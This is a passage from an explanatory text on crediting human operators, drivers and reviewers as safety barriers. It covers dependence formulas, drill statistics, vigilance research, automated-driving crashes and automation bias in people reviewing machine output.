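Suppose a worker sets a valve wrongly once in 100 times, and a second worker who checks it would miss an error once in 100 times. If the two were independent, a wrong setting would get past both of them once in 10,000 times. THERP has five formulas for cases in which they are not. In each, N is the checker's failure rate when working independently, and the result is the checker's failure rate once the first worker has made a mistake:

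| Dependence | Formula | Checker's failure rate if N = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The formula for low dependence amounts to assuming that the checker automatically repeats the first worker's mistake one time in 20 and otherwise works independently. For moderate dependence the share is one in 7, and for high dependence one in 2. Therefore, even a checker who never made an independent mistake would reduce the risk only by a factor of 20, 7 or 2, respectively.

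A PFD of 0.1 for the checker is therefore reasonable only if dependence is low. At moderate dependence the PFD is 0.15, and better training cannot bring it below 1 in 7 (about 0.14). To lower it further, the company would have to change what the two people share, for example by giving the checker a different drawing or a separate reading of the valve's position.

Choosing the level of dependence is difficult. Yang and Park question how Swain and Guttmann arrived at the values in the formulas (*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*). The Halden results also suggest that analysts apply the formulas too mechanically. Seven crews started bleed and feed too late to keep the steam generators from boiling dry, but all seven started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most analysis teams had used THERP's approach to predict how often crews would fail at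 this second chance, and their predicted rates were too high. At high dependence, at least half the crews should have failed again, and the chance of all seven succeeding would have been less than 1%. Moderate dependence fits better, since all seven would succeed about a third of the time.

The NRC concludes that analysts pay too much attention to fixed features, such as whether the same crew is using the same procedure, and too little to new information that could correct the original mistake. Its newer dependency method reflects this. The analyst first works out how two failures are related, and may then make a quick screening estimate or a fuller one. For the fuller estimate, the analyst identifies how the first failure changes the conditions for the second task and recalculates with IDHEAS-ECA.

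However, the crews' recovery is weak evidence for relying on a second checker. Changing conditions in the simulated reactor gave the crews new reasons to reconsider, which a second worker checking the same valve with the same faulty drawing would not have.

### What 98 successful drills can prove

Direct tests avoid many of these judgements. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer picked an operator at random, usually with little warning, and gave them a card describing an alarm and the time allowed. The operator then had to carry out the right response while the supervisor timed it.

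The companies ran 98 drills on 12 alarm responses, testing each response between 5 and 12 times. Every operator succeeded. Average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, so the typical operator finished in less than half the time allowed.

Ten clean drills are weak evidence for a PFD of 0.1, for the same reason as five clean cockpit tests. Operators who really failed one time in ten would still pass all ten drills 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Statisticians express this uncertainty with an upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound is:

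$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 29 | 0.098 |
| 98 | 0.030 |

It therefore takes 29 tests without a failure to support a PFD of 0.1 at this confidence level, or 46 tests if one operator fails. None of the 12 alarms had nearly enough drills to justify the credit by itself.

The NRC's analysis of the Halden crews used a Bayesian method, which combines the results with a starting assumption about the failure rate. For ten successes, it gives an upper bound of 0.17 on the failure rate. A company that accepted this method could support a PFD of 0.1 with fewer than 20 failure-free tests, but ten would be too few.

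Most sites cannot run 29 drills on one alarm quickly. If five operators each practise it once a year, roughly as Bridges and colleagues expect, the drills take almost six years, and some of the operators may have left by then. One shortcut is to pool the results for similar alarms. All 98 drills together give an upper bound of 0.03, well below 0.1.

Pooling works only if the tasks and operators are similar. The three sites believed they were, and suggested that testing 5 to 10% of the combinations of operator and task might be enough. But pooling can conceal a difficult alarm among easy ones. Four of the 12 responses had only five drills each. If operators failed one of those responses 30% of the time, the chance of five successful drills would still be about 17%, and the pooled figure would make that response look ten times more reliable than it was. Pooling is easier to defend within one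 site, for alarms with similar displays, instructions and time limits.

Drills are also less stressful than real emergencies, because operators know they are in no danger. To allow for this, Bridges and colleagues advise doubling the observed failure rate. That has no effect when no failures were observed, so doubling the upper bound makes more sense. To keep the doubled bound within 0.1, a company would need a bound of 0.05 from its drills, which takes 59 tests without a failure. The pooled bound would rise from 0.03 to 0.06 and still pass.

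The drills began when the operator received the card, so their biggest gap is that they did not test whether anyone would notice the alarm. Suppose operators miss 8% of alarms and fail 3% of the responses they do begin. The total PFD would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.11, which is too high for credit even before adding equipment failures. The 98 drills are good evidence that trained operators can carry out these responses in time once they know about the problem. To support the full credit, the companies would also have to set off the alarm without warning during ordinary work and count how often operators respond.

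### Why aviation does without the numbers

The FAA does not consider such calculations feasible for aircraft crews. The industry's alternative is to examine the consequences of each error. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes how a team of pilots, engineers and human factors specialists might do this. The team identifies a possible error, such as entering the wrong heading, and judges how severe the consequences could be if nothing helped the crew. It then adds the protections in the design, such as a warning that lets the crew correct the heading, and judges the severity again. If the consequences are still "hazardous" or "catastrophic", the design should be improved. The team may consider how likely the error is only after it has considered every practicable protection, and even then it decides only whether the error is "reasonably expected in service".

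The advantage of this order is that a manufacturer cannot dismiss a deadly error at the start by assigning it a low probability. GAMA also notes that tests may miss rare errors, and that trying to provoke a particular error can alert the pilots to it. It does not want tests to produce statistics on error rates. But deciding which errors are "reasonably expected" takes a great deal of judgement. Even an error that a pilot makes during a test does not automatically qualify, because the team may decide that the pilot was not properly qualified or that the equipment was not working correctly.

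Simple arithmetic supports the FAA's doubts. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and causes a crash if the crew responds wrongly. To limit such crashes to one in a billion hours, crews could respond wrongly no more than once in 10,000 times. A manufacturer would need about 30,000 simulator tests without a failure to show that, and the Halden study gives little reason to trust an estimate instead.

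But leaving out the number amounts to assuming that crews never fail. If crews in the example failed one time in 100, there would be a crash every 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the limit. Even without the true rate, this calculation shows that the design depends on a level of human reliability that no realistic test could demonstrate, which is a strong reason to make the fault rarer or less dangerous.

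Rough numbers can also be checked and corrected. Researchers in the simulator studies could show that the analysts were too optimistic because the analysts had given figures such as 0.02, which could be compared with seven failures in 14 attempts. A verdict that crews can "reasonably" cope is much harder to prove wrong. The FAA's checks are a sensible way to decide whether a crew's response deserves any credit. A manufacturer that also repeated its calculation with crew failure rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would learn how much of the aircraft's safety depends on that decision.

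## Sustained attention and taking back control

The 98 drills did not test whether operators would notice a problem, and in many jobs noticing is the hard part. Someone who watches a radar screen, checks luggage or supervises an automated car has to notice a problem that may appear once in thousands of cases. In the car, the driver may then have only seconds to take over.

### Mackworth's clock test

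During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He built a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in equal steps and occasionally made a double step, which the observer had to report.

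People become worse at detecting rare events as they keep watching for them, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about the work of tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. In later studies with other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it began within a few minutes.

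Mackworth also tried several remedies for the decrement. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference. An analyst should therefore give no credit for a procedure that merely tells operators to stay alert.

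### Why people detect less

People may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling them apart from everything else, which psychologists call a loss of *sensitivity*. They may also have started to demand stronger evidence before reporting anything, which is a stricter *criterion*. False alarms help to separate the two explanations, because a stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as detections. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

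$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of signals that the person reports, F is the share of other events that they report by mistake, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher starts by reporting 80% of signals and 5% of other events, which gives a d′ of about 2.49. An hour later, the watcher reports 70% of signals and 2.5% of other events. The share of signals missed has risen from 20% to 30%, but d′ is almost unchanged at about 2.48, so only the criterion has changed. If false alarms had stayed at 5%, d′ would have dropped to 2.17.

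Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline in detection during a watch to a shift in the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a signal. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, usually fell too. The average drop between the first and last part of a watch was 0.71 relative to the unexplained variation in people's scores.

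Critics replied that many of these tasks were so easy that people made almost no false alarms. A false alarm rate near zero cannot fall much further, so when people adopt a stricter criterion, only their detections fall, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. In one experiment, people had to report words for four-legged animals, and some also saw words for other creatures as decoys. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and decoys, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses are artefacts of this kind, but think the critics go too far if they reject every reported loss. Brief lapses, in which people stop attending to the display, can produce the same pattern.

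The cause of the vigilance decrement is still disputed, although Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decrement itself one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. The choice of remedy depends on the cause. Breaks and interruptions may help with lapses, while feedback on missed signals may better suit an overly strict criterion. The cause makes no difference to the PFD, since a missed signal is a failure either way.

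### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have only just started work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this with simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

A watcher in Mackworth's test could miss a signal by blinking, but a baggage image stays on the screen until the person moves on. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly, which partly explains why they miss targets. Mind wandering may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering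 was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

This *rare-target effect* can make a test of human reliability badly misleading. An analyst who tested Wolfe's participants with targets in half the images would measure a PFD of 0.07, low enough for the usual credit in LOPA. With targets in 1% of images, the PFD would be 0.30, three times the limit for that credit. Many real faults are rarer still. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

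The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). Professional training does not prevent the effect either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport security officers.

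The evidence on rare targets bears less on operators who answer alarms than on people who supervise automation or review its output.

### From the laboratory to real work

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that the classic vigilance decrement is partly a product of the laboratory, where experimenters force people to monitor something they would not otherwise watch. Another reason for caution is that Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the tasks that produce the classic decrement and those used to study vigilance in drivers.

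European rules limit airport security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. The limit is not based on studies of baggage, so it seems to come from vigilance research. In a simulated task, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no fall in performance over 60 minutes, with or without breaks.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at an international airport, reported in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a stretch, while 19 others kept to the 20-minute rule. In the long sessions, detection stayed stable when the workload was low or average. It fell over time only when the screeners had many images to get through, because they sped up. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez had found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their miss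 rate rose from 6% to 8% after 20 minutes and 13% after 30.

These results are reassuring for baggage screening, but they are weaker evidence about other jobs. The screeners in the long sessions could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. They also received regular test images with immediate feedback, and feedback was one of the few things that helped in Mackworth's experiments. Someone watching an automated car that runs for weeks without a fault gets no such tests or feedback.

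A much larger test took place in English breast screening, where two experts examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of 30 to 50. If both read a batch in the same order, they could be least attentive for the same women, which would make the second reading less independent. Researchers therefore had the second expert read some batches in reverse. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres (*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*), but the new order did not improve cancer detection (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). Any decline in attention within a batch was probably too small, or varied too much between readers, for the order to matter.

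*Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than 10 hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final report rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of a shift.

Together, these studies do not support a universal 20-minute limit. It is safer to measure how well people detect faults at the real workload, at the end of a real shift, and with faults as rare as they are in practice.

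### False weapons in real luggage

Airports already measure how well screeners detect weapons during normal work. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. This is a seeded test, which presents people with known faults to measure how often they catch them. Typically 1% to 4% of bags receive a false weapon. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine shows whether the weapon was false and, if so, the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener misses the false weapon, they see a message telling them they missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

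The largest study of the method covers 1,199,838 false weapons and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They used *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

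$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In the first six months, scores based on 93 false weapon images per screener had a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison of groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would take about 3.9 times as many images, or roughly 360. In the last six months, it would have taken 728, more than any screener saw. Most screeners were by then detecting nearly all the images, so their scores barely differed. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images.

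The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found the item in 79% of these 1,184 covert tests. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item. But screeners found a larger share of the false weapons than of the real items. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger offer a likely reason in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). Screeners rated 34% of a sample of projected images as containing visible artefacts or showing an unrealistic scene.

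An analyst estimating a PFD for these screeners should therefore start from the covert tests, which give 0.21, and use the projected images to track changes over time. The projection data also omit false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would get a perfect score. The 0.21 figure itself depends on how difficult the airport made its tests.

Threat image projection is also meant to keep screeners attentive by making threats less rare, but the evidence for this is weaker. Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets helped, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved. Screeners who see threats only as projections may also assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no projected weapon. Covert tests help prevent this.

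The method provides far more data on human performance than drills do. A fuel depot might need six years to run 29 drills on one alarm, while the average screener at this airport faced 345 false weapons every six months.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A supervisor who finds a fault must then deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the hardest part of the work and takes away the practice they need to do it.

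Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with those they could not automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and without practice they lose their manual skills and their feel for how the process responds. When the machine fails, the situation is probably unusual, so the operator needs more skill than in ordinary work. The operator must also work out what the process is doing before acting, while someone already in control would know. If the designer installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time.

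The most reliable automation may therefore require the most training, because it gives people the least practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and its driver fails to correct one in ten, causing one accident in 10,000 hours. The manufacturer then makes the car ten times more reliable. If drivers now trust it so much that they miss half its mistakes, accidents fall only to one in 20,000 hours. An analyst who kept the old PFD of 0.1 would predict one in 100,000.

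Bainbridge warned of a tendency, but her argument does not prove that automation makes systems less safe. In this example, the better car still halves the accidents. The error is to assume that the driver's reliability stays the same when the machine changes.

### How quickly people take over

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left more of the decision to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. The researchers attributed this to the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

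Later experiments, mostly in simulators, timed drivers as they took control of automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers who could resume control at their own pace took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

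Drivers also do not regain full control as soon as they touch the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A rule based on the average time would be unsafe, because accidents will come mainly from the slowest drivers. Drivers in these experiments also usually received a clear request to take over, so the times exclude the much harder task of noticing an unannounced fault.

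### How vehicle standards give credit to drivers

ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, gives explicit credit to drivers. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how many people could avoid the harm. This last rating is called *controllability*. Together the ratings determine a safety level from A, the least demanding, to D, the strictest. For a malfunction that could kill someone in a very common driving situation, the levels are:

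| Controllability class | Drivers or other road users who can avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |
| C2 | From 90% to just under 99% | C |
| C1 | At least 99% | B |

The step from D to C relaxes the target for random hardware failures from one per 100 million hours to one per 10 million. A manufacturer therefore gains a factor of 10 by showing that nine in ten drivers can cope, much as a process company does with a PFD of 0.1.

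The standard's guidance accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed as support for class C2, though it states that this demonstrates a success rate of only about 85% with 95% confidence. By the formula for failure-free tests, demonstrating 90% with the same confidence would take 29 successes and demonstrating 99% would take 299, so the class with the largest credit in the table is the hardest to prove by testing.

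Controllability ratings also assume that the driver is fit to drive and takes due care. That is reasonable for a fault in an ordinary car, whose driver is already steering, but much less so for a car that steers itself, because the automation affects how much care people take. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If a car fails to brake for an obstacle that its designers knew it might not recognise, nothing has malfunctioned, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, applies.

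UN Regulation 157 relies much less on the driver. It covers cars that keep their lane and speed by themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. Since 2023, it has allowed this at up to 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or deliberate movements. When it reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, and it must make this request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must slow to a stop, starting no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

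Ten seconds would be too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, and it is far less than the 30 minutes that nuclear regulators allow. The regulation can allow such a short time because the car must stop even if the driver is asleep. In LOPA terms, the driver's PFD could be 1 and a barrier would remain. But stopping can also be dangerous, because a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it.

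### The crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars had no such second barrier. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated system was driving, and an operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to intervene if the system failed. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

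The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly changed its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system's designers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, and it did not warn the operator until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking could not help, because Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving.

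That left the operator, who had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes. She was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down.

Nineteen minutes is long enough for a vigilance decrement, but that alone does not explain the crash, because the operator was not watching the road. The link is more indirect, in that a job with almost nothing to do makes a phone more tempting. Uber had done little to counter this. It had recently cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. The NTSB listed poor oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency among the contributing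 causes.

By the tests for a human barrier, Uber had a person with a clear task and, in principle, enough time. But Uber had no evidence that operators watched the road, even though it could have checked using its own cameras. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### Hands-free driving

Ordinary drivers now have a job similar to that of Uber's operator, without pay or special training. In *partial automation*, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 that involved Ford's BlueCruise system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

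In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at almost 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane at night, killing the stopped car's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or swerved. In both cases, the driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped car.

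Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow down for stationary vehicles, because its sensors might mistake a bridge or sign for a car and brake without cause. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Ford also told investigators that it did not expect the current generation of emergency braking to react reliably to a stationary car at night and at highway speed. The driver was therefore almost the only barrier against hitting a stationary vehicle, and probably did not know it.

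That barrier was weakest when the automation was on. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road for longer and used their devices more than when they drove themselves. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a hearing that the systems are convenient but do not improve safety, according to the Associated Press's *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, likewise studied two manufacturers' cars and found no lower crash rate for those with partial automation than for similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. But the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the study is weak evidence about newer hands-free systems.

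The two crashes also had other causes. The Philadelphia driver was speeding and impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the impairment. The San Antonio driver is the clearer example of a sober person who stopped supervising.

### Monitoring the driver

Both Fords had a camera that checked where the driver was looking and gave a warning after 5 seconds of looking away. In San Antonio, the driver's last 5 seconds went as follows:

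| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for one second in total, in glances too short for him to recognise a stopped car. But each glance reset the timer, so the camera system counted him as attentive. He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and over the last 30 seconds he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds. The warnings made him look back briefly, but he did not resume supervising the car.

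In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver facing the windshield for the last 5 seconds. She was holding a rectangular object, probably her phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position and had him look at a phone there. The system consistently classified him as looking at the road, because the camera sat on the steering column and could not see what was between his eyes and the windshield.

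Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. The car must warn the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, or after glances that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. It must also detect a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The San Antonio driver would very likely have triggered the cumulative warning, but it is less certain that he would have responded to it better than to the two warnings he received.

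The NTSB asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require monitoring that counts repeated short glances and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. The European Union requires distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026. Such systems can show that a driver is looking in the right direction, which is necessary for crediting the driver as a safety barrier, but not that the driver has understood what is ahead. Ford's system also did not try to detect drowsiness or impairment.

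Regulators also lack the data to estimate how often drivers fail. US manufacturers must report certain crashes that involve partial automation, but only if they learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum. Tesla, whose cars transmit crash data automatically, accounted for about 85% of the crashes reported between July 2021 and December 2025, while nine manufacturers reported fewer than 10 each. The NTSB concluded that the database is probably incomplete, so a manufacturer's low count is not evidence that its drivers are reliable.

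Improving the automatic barrier is another way to reduce the dependence on drivers. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and to start braking automatically at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began to brake at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. By its figures, the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to under 1%. No one can make a comparable calculation for a driver monitoring system, because its benefit depends on what the driver does after the warning.

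### Safety attendants and remote assistants

Companies that test or run driverless cars still use people as barriers. A safety attendant in the car has the same task as the operator in Tempe, so the same conditions apply. The company can measure attention with cameras, limit shift length, and keep emergency braking active. It can also run seeded tests on a closed track by making the car drift or ignore an obstacle without warning. A record of uneventful miles is poor evidence for crediting the attendant, because one who never looks up will also have an uneventful trip if the car makes no mistakes.

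A remote assistant works from an office and typically answers queries from a car whose software cannot determine how to proceed, for instance whether it may drive around a parked truck. If the car stops first and waits, the assistant has time to think, and the job is closer to reviewing than to taking over. If the car is about to hit someone, the assistant has to receive the video, understand an unfamiliar scene and send a command within a few seconds. In Tempe, a remote assistant would have had at most 5.6 seconds, and the car did not detect an emergency until the last 1.2. An analyst can therefore consider credit for the assistant's answers to a stationary car, but should set the PFD to 1 for sudden hazards. Even for a stationary car, the credit depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and the system in Tempe did not request any.

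## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

A remote assistant helping a stopped self-driving car has time to think, and so does a doctor checking an AI system's diagnosis. Even when they are alert, such reviewers can let a mistake through, because the machine's answer affects what they look at and what they believe.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. Psychologists call the first a *commission error* and the second an *omission error*. A doctor makes a commission error by agreeing with software that wrongly labels a harmless mole as cancer, and an omission error by missing a tumour because the software did not mark it on the image.

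Automation bias can affect the first case of the day because, unlike the vigilance decrement, it does not depend on a long watch. To measure automation bias, researchers have to compare how people handle the same faults with and without the machine.

### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made this comparison in the 1990s with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The researchers had told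 the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that the instructions were wrong.

These students did not think the aid was perfect. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Merely telling reviewers that a machine makes mistakes is therefore weak protection. The students who made the most errors tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and relieved them of some responsibility.

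Students with the aid did perform better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A company looking only at the total would rightly conclude that the aid helped, but would not notice how often people missed its failures.

Professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared. Asking reviewers whether they checked the evidence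 is therefore much less reliable than observing them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines this research with earlier work on *complacency*, the insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

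Automation bias is therefore partly a problem of attention, and the machine influences where reviewers direct it. One reviewer may never open the patient's scan because the software usually finds everything. Another may study the scan, see something that contradicts the software, and decide the software must be right. Both approve the same error, but a rule requiring reviewers to open the scan would help only the first.

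### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

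| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, because a rating can be off by one step without changing the patient's treatment.

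Language models may make the problem worse because they present wrong answers fluently and confidently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or other sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

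Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the average difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both received good advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

The control group in this trial received correct advice, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Wrong AI recommendations reduced the participants' accuracy to well below their baseline.

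### What happens to the credit

Suppose a company uses an AI system to process insurance claims, and the system gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every result. When this reviewer looked for errors in claims without seeing any verdict from the AI system, he or she missed 10% of them. An analyst who treats the two as independent multiplies the figures:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5% of claims

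Now suppose the reviewer misses half the errors when the AI system presents them as finished results:

0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5% of claims

In 1,000 claims, 25 errors get through instead of 5. The reviewer's PFD is therefore 0.5, and the analysis should credit the review with reducing errors by a factor of 2 instead of 10. The formula for high dependence between two workers would give a similar PFD.

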